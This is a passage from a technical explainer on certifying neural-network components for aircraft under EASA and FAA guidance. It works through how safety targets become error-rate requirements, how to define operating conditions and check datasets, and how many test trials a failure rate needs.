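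Under a broader definition of learned behaviour, ACAS X, the newest family of standards for collision avoidance systems, would be an earlier example. It replaced hand-designed scenarios with weighted risk models that the FAA describes as developed through machine learning. Its designers wrote a model of how aircraft move and computed tables of advice by optimising over it, so no person chose the individual values. But they did not train a network on examples. ACAS X is therefore a much stronger precedent for approving behaviour that a computer worked out than for relying on a dataset.

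### Three applicants compared

The applicants in this table are hypothetical, and each uses a frozen network trained by supervised learning.

| Applicant's product | Levels | In the United States | In Europe | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a fuel-saving altitude to airline pilots | DAL D, AI Level 1 | Propose an issue paper on the Collins pattern and implement the network under DO-178C | Agree a certification review item based on Concept Paper Issue 2 | Whether each authority will accept the other's findings |
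| Marks the runway on a display in clear weather, where an error would be a major failure | DAL C, AI Level 1 | Open an issue paper early and organise the work around the ED-324 draft | Do the same through a certification review item, and follow the progress of NPA 2025-07 | How to show performance on images the network has never seen |
| Steers an airliner to the runway in fog | DAL A, AI Level 2 | Begin with a less critical version, since no agreed method exists | Redesign the system, since EASA will not initially accept a learned item at this level | Whether other equipment can take over the Level A duty |

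## Turning an aircraft safety target into a requirement on the model

A hazard assessment produces rates per flight hour, but a test on a set of images measures only the share that the network gets wrong. To relate the two, engineers need to know how often the aircraft lands, how often the situation in question arises, and how the system combines the network's outputs for single images.

Conventional software development has no such step, but EASA expects one for learned components. Where the safety assessment is quantitative, EASA wants performance measures that conservatively estimate the probability of each kind of failure.

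### Listing the wrong outputs and their effects

Our example is a hypothetical camera system that monitors the runway during the approach and warns the crew of a vehicle, an animal or debris on it. *Safe Integration of Machine Learning in Aircraft Platforms* discusses a similar theoretical system for obstacles on the ground. Because the pilots still look out of the window, we assume that a missed obstacle is a major failure and a needless warning is a minor one.

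| Wrong output | Effect on the aircraft | Occasions on which it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | The crew get no warning and may land towards the obstacle | Landings with an obstacle |
| False alarm | The crew abandon a safe landing and fly another approach | Landings without an obstacle |
| Wrong position | The crew think the obstacle is beside the runway and continue | Landings with an obstacle |
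| Late answer | The warning comes after the crew can still avoid the obstacle | Landings with an obstacle |

The same wrong output can have far worse consequences on another aircraft. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) assesses a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. Three neural networks, each with its own camera, estimate the aircraft's sideways position and heading. The FAA-sponsored assessment classifies both the loss of these estimates and misleading estimates as catastrophic, because the autopilot uses them to steer.

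They also trace both failures to the networks. Image noise missing from the training data can make a network give a wrong position. If an image is too unfamiliar, a filter rejects it and the network produces nothing. The filter therefore replaces a wrong answer with a missing one, which is an improvement only if the aircraft can cope without the answer. A crew using the obstacle detector can cope, provided a failure message prompts them to look harder.

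Unlike a miss, which either happens or does not, a position error can be any size. Developers often report the average error, which obscures the large errors that matter for safety. In the network Paul and colleagues used, the average squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions tested. Even the night figure does not give the share of landings on which the aircraft would leave the runway.

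Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, proposes counting the errors that exceed a safety limit:

exceedance rate = number of errors larger than the limit ÷ number of examples

Suppose one network is always 1 metre off, and another is 0.5 metres off in 95 of 100 images and 10.5 metres off in the other five. Both have an average error of 1 metre. If the limit is 5 metres, the first network never exceeds it and the second exceeds it in 5% of images. Dalla Corte treats this exceedance rate as an estimate of the probability of failure if the data represent the operating conditions, the labels are accurate, conditions do not change over time, and exceeding the limit is a failure. The rate is an average across all the images, so developers should also compute it separately for conditions such as night and rain.

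### From a rate per hour to errors per landing

The limit for a major failure is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If the aircraft lands once every two flight hours, that allows 2 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous misses per landing. A miss can only happen when there is something to miss, and suppose that this is so on one landing in 1,000. Then:

tolerable miss rate = (target per hour × hours per landing) ÷ share of landings with an obstacle

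= (10⁻⁵ × 2) ÷ 10⁻³ = 0.02

The system may therefore miss at most 2% of obstacles. A false alarm is a minor failure, so its limit is 10⁻³ per hour, or 2 × 10⁻³ per landing. A false alarm is possible on nearly every landing, so the system may raise one on at most 0.2% of landings.

The 2% has to cover misses and any other error that leaves the crew no better off, such as a warning that comes too late or puts the obstacle beside the runway. The developers might allow 1.2% for misses, 0.5% for wrong positions and 0.3% for late warnings. They also have to allow for failures in other equipment, since a broken camera or display can lose the warning. If those failures take up half of the 2%, the network is left with 1%.

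The requirement is lenient mostly because the pilots are also looking out for obstacles. If nobody were looking out and a miss meant a collision with multiple deaths, the target would be 10⁻⁹ per hour and the system could miss only two obstacles in a million. An analyst who classifies a miss as major because of the pilots' lookout cannot also multiply the result by the chance that the pilots fail to see the obstacle, because that would count their lookout twice.

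A detector can meet both limits and still perform poorly. At those limits, it gives about one correct warning and two false ones over 1,000 landings. Crews who learn that most warnings are false may start to ignore them, which would invalidate the assumption that a false alarm is only a minor nuisance. The manufacturer may therefore need a stricter false-alarm limit than the hazard class requires.

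### When the assumed obstacle rate is wrong

The tolerable miss rate depends on how often landings involve an obstacle, which has nothing to do with the network. The table shows what happens if engineers designed the system to miss 2% of obstacles, assuming one obstacle per 1,000 landings, and that assumed rate was wrong.

| Actual share of landings with an obstacle | Miss rate that would meet the target | Dangerous misses per flight hour at a 2% miss rate |
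|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 200 | 0.4% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2% | 10⁻⁴ |

If obstacles are ten times as common as assumed, dangerous misses are too, even though the network performs as specified and its test results are accurate. An airline can cause this by flying to airfields with more wildlife. Flight length also matters: a commuter aircraft that lands every half hour could miss only 0.5% of obstacles and still meet the safety target.

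The calculation also gives an absurd answer when obstacles are very rare. If an obstacle is present in one in 50,000 landings, a detector that never detects anything would meet the target. A specification therefore needs a separate requirement for how well the function must work to be useful.

The requirements should therefore state the assumed obstacle rate alongside the miss rate derived from it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on carrying assumptions about operations into model development.

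### Why ten images are not ten chances

The 2% limit applies to obstacles, but the network processes individual images, and each obstacle appears in many of them. Suppose the network misses an obstacle in 30% of images, and the system warns the crew if the network detects it in at least one of ten images. If the ten results were independent, the chance of missing the obstacle in all ten would be 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, so even this mediocre network would easily meet the limit.

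Consecutive images are far from independent, though. They show the same obstacle in the same light through the same raindrop on the lens, and a frozen network tends to produce similar outputs for similar images. At the other extreme, the network might recognise 70% of obstacles in every image of them and miss the other 30% in every image. Its miss rate would then be 30% per landing as well as per image.

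Less dependence than that can still spoil the result. Suppose the network never detects 3% of obstacles, perhaps dark tyres on wet asphalt, and misses the others in about 28% of images, independently each time. The overall miss rate per image is again 30%. With ten images, the system nearly always detects the ordinary obstacles, but it misses the 3% however many images it processes, which breaks the limit.

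More images make false alarms more likely. If one detection is enough to trigger a warning and errors are independent, limiting false alarms to 0.2% of landings allows a false detection in only about 0.02% of images. Designers therefore usually want several detections before the system issues a warning, but this increases the number of misses. To find out how often a given rule produces false alarms and misses, testers have to run whole approaches and score each one as a single success or failure.

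### The emergency braking system

*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) assesses a system with this structure. While the aircraft taxis, a neural network checks images from a forward camera for No Entry signs, and a controller warns the crew or applies the brakes. Several of the researchers also worked on the runway sign classifier. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) adapts the example, corrects the assessment and uses it to derive requirements on the network.

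Pai considers only the warning, not automatic braking. The pilots' lookout remains the main protection, and the warning helps if something distracts them. Loss or malfunction of the warning is therefore a minor failure, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

#### Finding the limit for one sign

Analysts divide up such a target with a *fault tree*, a diagram that works down from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Dmitriev and colleagues allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the network misses. For a four-hour flight, this equals 10⁻⁴ per hour, a tenth of the target for the warning. They assumed that a flight passes two No Entry signs on average, so they halved the per-flight figure to get 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

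Pai describes the result as a limit per flight in some places and per taxi operation in others. The sensible reading is a limit per sign, because the calculation divides by the number of signs and the rest of it concerns a single sign.

Pai also redrew the tree. The original assessment treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. But a warning can be missing even when all the equipment is working, so Pai classifies it as a malfunction, alongside false warnings. The new tree leaves out errors in ordinary software, as standard practice requires, but departs from that practice by including poor performance by the network as an event with a probability.

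#### From one sign to one image

The system uses twelve consecutive images to decide whether there is a sign. That number follows from how often the network produces an answer and how much time it has to detect the sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the network must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. At that speed, the aircraft travels 46 metres if the pilot takes three seconds to react, and another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. A correct answer after that is too late and counts as a miss.

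Pai assumes that each image has the same probability p of a miss and that misses are independent. If the system needs at least six detections among the twelve images, seven or more misses mean that it overlooks the sign. The binomial formula gives the probability of this:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways that i of the 12 images can be misses. Pai finds that the result equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Requiring seven detections would lower this value of p to between 0.08 and 0.09, and requiring five would raise it to between 0.17 and 0.18. Pai keeps the six-detection rule and sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.

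Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution instead of the binomial and accepted a miss rate of up to 0.19 per image, with five detections needed. For those values, the binomial formula gives a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit for one sign.

Pai ends up with ten requirements, several of which state the same limit in two ways.

| What the requirement limits | Value |
|---|---|
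| Probability of missing a sign | Below 2 × 10⁻⁴, so at least 0.9998 for detecting it |
| Rule for combining images | Confirm a sign at six detections, reject it at seven misses |
| Probability of a miss in one image | At most 0.1, so at least 0.9 for a detection |
| Share of misses among the twelve images | At most 0.187 |
| True miss rate on new images (generalisation error) | At most 0.124 |
| Miss rate on the test images | At most 0.1, so at least 0.9 for detections |

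The gap between 0.1 in testing and 0.124 in reality leaves a margin for the network doing worse on new images. EASA asks for such margins and, if one becomes impractically large, suggests constraining the training further or changing the system's design.

The share of 0.187 is harder to justify. It is the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by twelve, and it allows only two misses in a sequence. A network that misses exactly 10% of images, independently, would miss more than two in about 11% of sequences, even though the system accepts up to six misses. The share may be useful as a warning sign, but it contradicts the other requirements when applied as a limit on every sequence.

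Pai also calculates how many images it takes to estimate the miss rate closely enough. If ε is the acceptable error in the estimate and δ the acceptable chance of a larger error, *Hoeffding's inequality* gives:

number of images ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

With ε = 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ = 0.001, the required sample is 26,393 independent images. Frames from the same approach to a sign are not independent, so a few hundred filmed approaches would not be enough, however many frames they contained.

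#### The assumptions

The derivation assumes that the camera works normally, that the data reach each part of the system intact and in order, and that preparing the images does not distort them. It also assumes that nothing in view resembles a No Entry sign, so the calculation leaves out false detections. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic until a later version covers false detections.

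The assumption that misses are independent is false, as Pai acknowledges, because the images are consecutive frames of one scene. Pai defends the assumption on the grounds that the formula only sets the requirements. Engineers must use realistic image sequences, not the formula, to show that the component meets them.

This is a reasonable way to choose a first design target. However, a network can meet the requirement on single images without meeting the safety target. Pai argues that verifying a network against the requirements is enough, since random behaviour lies between always being right and always being wrong. But a network that recognises nine signs in ten in every frame and never recognises the tenth has an acceptable miss rate of 10% per image, while also missing 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit. Only a test that counts signs, or at least whole sequences, would detect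 this failure, so safety depends on the first requirement in the table, and the image figure is mainly a guide for developers.

### Should a learned component have a failure probability?

Pai took a side in an unsettled dispute by putting the network into the fault tree, where the standard method assigns probabilities only to hardware failures. The conventional view is that a frozen network's wrong answers are design errors, like those of any other software, because the same image always produces the same answer. On this view, a failure rate would treat those errors as if they were random.

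Pai answers that the randomness comes from the inputs. Nobody can predict which images an aircraft will meet, but each kind of image occurs with some frequency, and the network's probability of failure is the total frequency of the kinds it gets wrong. Suppose a network fails on every backlit sign in fog and on nothing else. If one sign in 200 is backlit in fog, the network's failure probability is 0.5%, even though the network itself is deterministic. Pai proves that for yes-or-no tasks this probability equals the generalisation error, if every wrong answer counts the same.

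The argument is sound, but it also applies to an ordinary program with a bug, which fails whenever it receives certain inputs. It therefore cannot explain why a network should be given a failure rate and a program should not. A better reason is that developers correct a bug once they find it, whereas the detector's requirement allows it to miss 2% of obstacles, so only a rate accurately describes what the manufacturer is offering.

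There is also a precedent outside machine learning. *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, by Melcher, Cruz and colleagues, describes a way to put limits on the probabilities of missed and false detections in a system that triggers an abort on a crewed launch vehicle.

The practical objections are more serious than the objection in principle. A failure probability holds only for a particular mix of inputs. If backlit signs in fog become twice as common, the network in the example fails twice as often. Pai accepts this and applies the figure only to a period in which the mix stays stable. A low average failure rate also does not guarantee a low rate at each airport, since the network may fail on every visit to one with an unusual sign.

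Multiplying two networks' error rates gives the rate at which both fail only if their errors are independent. In that case, two networks that each miss 1% of obstacles would both miss one obstacle in 10,000. EASA tells applicants who duplicate a function to check that the errors are uncorrelated.

EASA uses failure probabilities, though it admits in a footnote to its guidance that connecting them to safety analysis is "challenging". The performance guarantees in *CoDANN II*, a report EASA wrote with the company Daedalean, assume that the data in both development and flight are independent samples of the operating conditions. Successive video frames are not independent. The report also recommends studying individual failures more closely instead of simply counting them towards the permitted probability, because developers may be able to correct a systematic error.

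Neither Pai nor EASA would let the number replace the design assurance level, and Pai expects authorities to demand both. How the two fit together is less clear. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA memorandum that Pai co-wrote, lists the kinds of evidence an applicant needs but does not specify how much is enough for a given criticality.

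There is a good case for using a number for the obstacle detector, because the crew are also looking for obstacles and designers can judge whether the system is roughly adequate even from an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two. If the aircraft depended on the detector alone, the limit of two misses in a million would be smaller than the likely errors in the assumptions behind it, and a fault tree containing that figure would look far more precise than the evidence allowed.

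## Defining the operating conditions and the data

A limit such as "miss at most 2% of obstacles" has no meaning until someone states which landings it covers. A learned detector has no low-level requirements for individual situations, so its training examples partly serve as those requirements. If none of the examples shows a wet runway, nobody has specified how the detector should behave on one, and a reviewer reading the code or the weights will not notice the omission.

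Reviewers therefore have to check data much as they would check requirements. EASA's *data quality requirements* cover the data's origin, accuracy, resolution, labelling and protection from corruption in storage. They build on ED-76A, an existing standard for processing aeronautical data. Applicants must also show that the data cover the operating conditions in the right proportions and that the test data are independent of the training data. Conventional practice helps much less with these two points, and checking coverage requires a written ODD to compare the data with.

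### Writing the ODD

EASA distinguishes the *operational domain* (OD), the range of conditions for the whole system, from the ODD, the range for the learned part alone. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2025) warn in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* that the car industry uses "ODD" for what EASA calls the OD. The ODD is often narrower than the OD, but it can be wider. For example, developers might train a runway detector on steeper approaches than the aircraft will fly, so that it works reliably near the limit of the OD.

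EASA states what an ODD must contain but not how to write one. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, by a team at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), provides a five-step procedure. For a camera that guides an aircraft to the runway, the steps would be as follows.

1. Engineers write a *concept of operations*, which describes who uses the system and for what. It includes scenarios in which the system is outside its permitted conditions.
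2. They list the parameters of the OD with their ranges, under fixed surroundings (the runway), environment (weather) and moving things (the aircraft itself). They mark each entry as included or excluded.
3. They divide the system into functions and identify those that the learned component will perform.
4. They derive the ODD by keeping the parameters that matter to the component and restating them as the component receives them. A camera registers haze as low contrast, for example. Sensor effects such as blur from vibration join the list here. Experts then review the result, and the team recommends also checking it against relevant standards and additional datasets.
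5. They use the ODD to help choose the network's inputs and design.

EASA also wants applicants to record when the range of one parameter depends on another. For example, when visibility is two kilometres, a camera cannot see a runway four kilometres away.

Under the DLR procedure, any parameter missing from the list counts as having no effect on the system. Someone has to validate that assumption, which is difficult for a parameter nobody thought of.

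### How quickly combinations multiply

Suppose the engineers describe the landing camera's daytime approaches with five parameters and divide each into bands. (The figures are invented.)

| Parameter | Range | Number of bands |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.5 to 5 km | 9 |
| Glide angle | 2° to 4° | 4 |
| Angle between the sun and the camera's line of sight | 0° to 180° | 6 |
| Visibility | 2–3, 3–5, 5–10 and over 10 km | 4 |
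| Runway type | Asphalt, concrete or grass | 3 |

There are 9 × 4 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 2,592 combinations, or cells. In the lowest visibility band, the camera cannot see the runway from the four distance bands beyond 3 km. That rules out 4 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 288 cells and leaves 2,304.

One approach passes through many distance bands, but the sun, the weather and the runway hardly change during the descent. The conditions other than distance define 288 kinds of approach, so collecting a hundred examples of each would take 28,800 approaches. If the engineers add brightness, contrast and blur with five bands each, the number of cells, counting distance, grows 125-fold from 2,304 to 288,000.

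EASA expects evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls this "a significant engineering hurdle" as the number of parameters grows. A less demanding measure is *pairwise coverage*, which requires every possible pair of bands from two different parameters to appear somewhere in the data. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), EASA anticipates this measure in one of its objectives. The landing camera has 255 possible pairs with five parameters and only 720 with all eight. But the data can contain every pair and still lack a dangerous combination of three conditions, such as haze over a concrete runway with the sun straight ahead.

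### The framework applied to collision avoidance

The DLR team tried its procedure on PYCASX, a research system modelled on the ACAS X collision avoidance family. The ACAS X advice tables are hard to fit into current avionics, so PYCASX uses neural networks to reproduce them in less memory. One network gives vertical advice and another horizontal, so the team wrote an ODD for each.

A parameter's range can change completely when it is restated as a network input. The system works between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but only the height difference between the two aircraft matters to the vertical network. The team calculated the range of that difference from other entries in the ODD. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the ODD extends up to 60 seconds ahead. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends at that rate, the difference changes by 10,000 feet in 60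 seconds, so the ODD covers differences of up to 10,000 feet either way.

The team compared its horizontal ODD with an earlier one for the same task in the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of EASA's research project on approving machine learning. The earlier version has six ranges: one time, two angles, two speeds and a distance. The new one has 16 attributes according to the text and 18 according to the table. The additions include how quickly the aircraft can turn, which the best advice depends on, and the type of aircraft, without which helicopter encounters would have entered the data unnoticed.

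Other additions contribute less. Two entries set the GPS error to zero, and another sets the pilot's reaction time to zero, as earlier research had done. Real pilots don't react instantly, and the team notes that a system must allow for the delay to give its advice early enough.

The team also criticises the earlier ODD for not stating how each parameter is distributed, which EASA requires. But its own ODD gives distributions only for constants and leaves the rest until the data exist. This is practical but circular, because the ODD is supposed to guide the collection of those data.

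The team acknowledges that the table format also cannot express conditions that link several parameters or that change over time. For the landing camera, the table would have to keep the 288 impossible cells.

The PYCASX team judged that its trial fully met eight of the eleven requirements drawn from EASA's guidance and partly met the other three. This was a single trial on a well-studied problem that already has standards. The team suggests next trying the procedure on a more data-driven task that no standard yet covers. A landing camera would be one example.

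### Testing for completeness and representativeness

EASA calls a dataset *complete* if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and *representative* if its key characteristics are distributed as they will be in operation. These aims conflict. A dataset with a hundred images in every cell is complete but has far too many images of rare conditions to be representative, while a year of recordings from ordinary flights may be representative and still leave many cells empty.

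One way to test rare conditions thoroughly and still estimate the failure rate in service is to collect extra examples of those conditions, then weight the results by how often each condition occurs. Suppose a network fails on 10% of images with a low sun ahead and on 1% of all others. If half the test images show a low sun, the measured failure rate is 5.5%. If only 1% of real approaches face a low sun, the expected rate in service is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.1%. If the estimate of how often low sun occurs is wrong, the weighted rate will be wrong too.

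To check that the data are complete, EASA suggests counting the data points in each cell. It also mentions *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, so that the data can be plotted along two or three of them. An empty patch in the plot may mean that data are missing or that the combination of values cannot occur. The plot can also hide gaps because it reduces many dimensions to two or three.

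For representativeness, applicants can use standard statistical tests on one parameter at a time. The *chi-square test* suits categories. If 70% of landings are on asphalt, 25% on concrete and 5% on grass, a sample of 1,000 independent images should contain about 700, 250 and 50 of each. Suppose it contains 730, 240 and 30. Then:

χ² = (730 − 700)² ÷ 700 + (240 − 250)² ÷ 250 + (30 − 50)² ÷ 50 ≈ 9.7

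With three categories, a representative sample would give a value above 6.0 only one time in twenty, so this sample probably contains too few grass runways. For continuous parameters such as visibility, the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares the share of the data below each value with the expected share and takes the largest gap. If 30% of approaches but 12% of images have visibility below 5 km, the largest gap is at least 0.18.

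Both tests require the true distribution, which is often the hardest thing to find out. They also assume independent samples, but frames from the same approach are not independent. A dataset can also pass on every parameter separately and still have the wrong combinations of parameters, for example if all its hazy images show asphalt. EASA advises applicants to set the requirements for a test before choosing it, so that they do not choose a test because the data pass it.

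These methods work for parameters that someone can list and measure. EASA says that nobody can codify all possible backgrounds in an image. For images it describes a *distribution discriminator*, a function that estimates the probability that a dataset comes from the intended conditions. Developers can check without labelled images that the function gives high values for suitable datasets and low values for unsuitable ones, but the result depends on which unsuitable datasets they try.

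### What MLEAP found when it tried the methods

The MLEAP Consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. It spent two years looking for usable methods and testing them on aviation tasks.

In one method, an assessor divides the data into meaningful groups and checks that each has enough examples. The researchers applied it to 94 million entries from the ACAS Xu collision avoidance tables. They divided the distance between aircraft into four risk levels, with limits they chose arbitrarily because they had no collision avoidance expert. About 95% of the entries fell into the "safe" group, beyond 2,000 feet, and none fell between 1,001 and 2,000 feet. In an earlier step, the data had nevertheless received full marks for having examples in every group.

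The researchers concluded that their groups were wrong, but chose not to redraw them to fit the data because the groups should come from expert knowledge. They were right, because groups drawn from the data would have made almost any dataset look adequate.

A second trial used about 76,000 recordings of air traffic speech. Women spoke in 25% of them, although they make up about 5% of pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians worldwide. They spoke in 5.6% of the pilots' recordings, close to the reference figure of about 5% for pilots, but in half of the controllers' recordings, compared with a reference figure of 20%. The researchers could find no suitable reference figures for accents.

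The surplus of female controllers makes the data less representative, but it probably helps the system understand women, so whether it is a fault depends on what the data is for. Bias would become a safety problem if it made a speech recogniser mishear instructions in certain accents. In a landing camera's data, bias is more likely to come from how developers collect images. Test crews tend to fly in good weather and from their home airports, so developers should record where and when each image was taken and compare this with the traffic they expect.

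The *MLEAP* executive summary, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, draws on over 80 references to identify more than fifteen factors that affect a dataset's completeness or representativeness. None of the tools the project tested could isolate even some of these factors, and the results remained "fuzzy" and needed expert interpretation. The consortium rates the whole field as immature and recommends combining several methods, some before training and some after it. As a first step, it suggests that applicants document which methods they chose and why, and that experts then judge whether this is enough. For now, calling a dataset complete is therefore a judgement that someone has to defend, and two competent assessors could disagree about it.

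### Errors in the labels

A wrong label amounts to a wrong requirement. EASA expects applicants to write and review labelling rules, and to set quality requirements for any outside company that does the labelling.

Random labelling mistakes do relatively little harm in training if there are enough examples, but consistent ones are worse. If every labeller marks the painted threshold instead of the end of the pavement, the network will learn to do the same, and test images labelled the same way will not reveal the error.

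Labelling errors can also hide failures. Suppose the test images for the obstacle detector contain 1,000 obstacles, and the labellers overlook 20 that are hard to see. The network also misses those 20, plus 10 of the 980 that have labels. Its measured miss rate is 10 ÷ 980, or about 1%, which meets the 2% limit, but its true miss rate is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3%.

A second person labelling the same images independently would catch some of these errors, but would probably also miss obstacles that are hard for anyone to see. Labels that don't depend on the image are safer. Developers can place the obstacles themselves and record their positions. They can calculate where runway corners should appear in the image from surveyed coordinates and the aircraft's measured position.

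### Keeping the test data separate

EASA wants the training, validation and test sets all to be complete and representative, so the collection has to be large enough to divide.

If developers shuffle all the frames from 50 filmed approaches and set some aside for testing, nearly every test frame will have an almost identical neighbour in the training set. They should at least keep all the frames from each approach in the same set. Keeping all the frames from each airport together is stricter, because it tests whether the network can find runways it has not seen before. EASA may accept some overlap between the sets for low-criticality systems but expects strict independence for more critical ones.

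Developers can also spoil a test set by using it too often. If they test twenty models on it and keep the one that scores best, they have partly selected it for its luck on those particular images. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) allow tests of several models but call for careful control, because otherwise the statistical guarantees may no longer hold.

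### Rare conditions and synthetic images

An *edge case* has a parameter near the end of its range, and a *corner case* combines unusual values of several parameters. Both take many flights to record. If a condition occurs on one approach in 2,000, collecting a hundred examples takes about 200,000 approaches. Developers can also discard these cases by accident, because data cleaning often removes outliers. EASA allows developers to remove outliers, depending on the effect on the data quality requirements, but an unusual image may be either a sensor fault or the only picture of a rare situation.

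EASA accepts two kinds of artificial data to fill gaps in a dataset. *Augmentation* alters real images, for example by rotating, flipping or cropping them. *Synthetic data* come from a simulator or another model. In either case, the ODD should limit what developers generate. For example, turning a landing image upside down creates a view no camera will record in normal operation, and mirroring the image reverses the runway number.

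Synthetic images also have to resemble the camera's real output, including its lens distortion, noise and blur. Developers can check this by recreating approaches that an aircraft has flown and running the network on both the real and synthetic images. The network should fail on the same approaches in both, as well as having similar average errors. Otherwise, the simulator is a poor guide to where the network will fail. EASA requires applicants to trace the origin of all data, so they should label synthetic images. It would also be sensible to report the results on synthetic images separately and keep a test set of real images.

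Even a good simulator draws only what its programmers thought to include. It can supply images for an empty cell in the ODD, but it is unlikely to reveal a parameter missing from the ODD, however many images it generates.

### Features nobody listed

Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reports that a missing parameter contributed to an error in which a neural network trained to detect aircraft identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. The training images included the Robinson R66 helicopter, whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped pylon, and the network had apparently learned to associate that shape with helicopters.

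An ODD probably could not have prevented this. Engineers would list distance, light and weather, but would be unlikely to list "triangular objects on the ground". A dataset could fill every cell and pass every statistical test without containing a cone. Expert review helps only if an expert thinks of the feature, and the DLR team acknowledges that developers do not know which patterns in the data matter most to a network.

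One proposed remedy is to derive the ODD from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded set of conditions as a point and surround it with a bell-shaped function, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new set of conditions x, they combine the values α₁(x) to α_N(x) from all N points:

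α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If three nearby points give 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the rest give almost nothing, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.73. The conditions belong to the ODD if this value reaches a threshold. The developers set the threshold using held-back valid samples, according to how many valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. If they also have examples known to lie outside the ODD, they narrow the bells near those examples until all of the examples are excluded.

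The method can capture dependencies that nobody wrote down. If no recorded approach shows a runway 4 km away in 2 km of visibility, the ODD will leave that combination out. But the ODD includes only parameters that someone chose to record, so it can't account for a traffic cone if no parameter describes one. The method also assumes that parameters vary independently near each point. And if developers derive the ODD from the same data that they later test for completeness, the data will look complete almost by definition. The DLR team found EASA's guidance unclear on whether applicants may derive an ODD from data.

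Another remedy is to detect inputs unlike the training data, which a monitor could also do in flight. Such a detector can work on the image itself, so nobody has to list its features in advance. However, if the detector is a neural network, it needs its own training data and assurance. Christensen and colleagues left such detectors out of their study because each would require another ODD. Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign that the network will get an image wrong. For example, the detector may not flag a photograph of an airfield with a cone in one corner, even if the network gets it wrong.

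Developers can also use explainability methods to find unwanted associations in the trained network, including errors like the one with the traffic cone. Developers can then add cones to the training data and the list of conditions, but they cannot tell how many similar associations remain.

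## Testing how the model performs on new inputs

Developers cannot list every association a network has learned, so they also measure how often it goes wrong on inputs that were not in its training data. A network's performance on such inputs is its *generalisation*. A test on held-back images only shows what the network did with those images, so developers need statistics and some assumptions about where the images came from to conclude anything about the next landing.

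### How many trials a failure rate needs

Suppose a detector misses each obstacle with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n obstacles without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of p or worse with confidence C, testers choose n so that a detector this bad would have at most a 1 − C chance of a clean run:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

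At 95% confidence and for small p, n is about 3 ÷ p.

| Requirement | Highest acceptable rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detector, crew also looking out | 2% of obstacles | 149 |
| A rate of one in a thousand | 10⁻³ | 2,995 |
| Warning of No Entry signs | 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs | 14,978 |
| Obstacle detector, nobody looking out | 2 × 10⁻⁶ of obstacles | About 1.5 million |
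| Catastrophic failure | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | About 3 billion hours |

The 95% is the probability that a detector exactly at the limit would fail the test, not the probability that the tested detector meets its limit.

Good detectors often fail the test too. One that misses 1% of obstacles, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of detecting all 149. If testers use 236 obstacles, they can allow one miss, which raises that detector's chance of passing to 32%. They must choose the number of obstacles beforehand, because if they keep adding more until the result looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. To have a good chance of passing, developers need either a detector far better than the requirement or many more trials.

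The rule assumes that the component does not change, and that the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions the aircraft will meet, in the same proportions. It also assumes that someone notices every failure, but wrong labels can hide some.

### Why testing stops short of one in a billion

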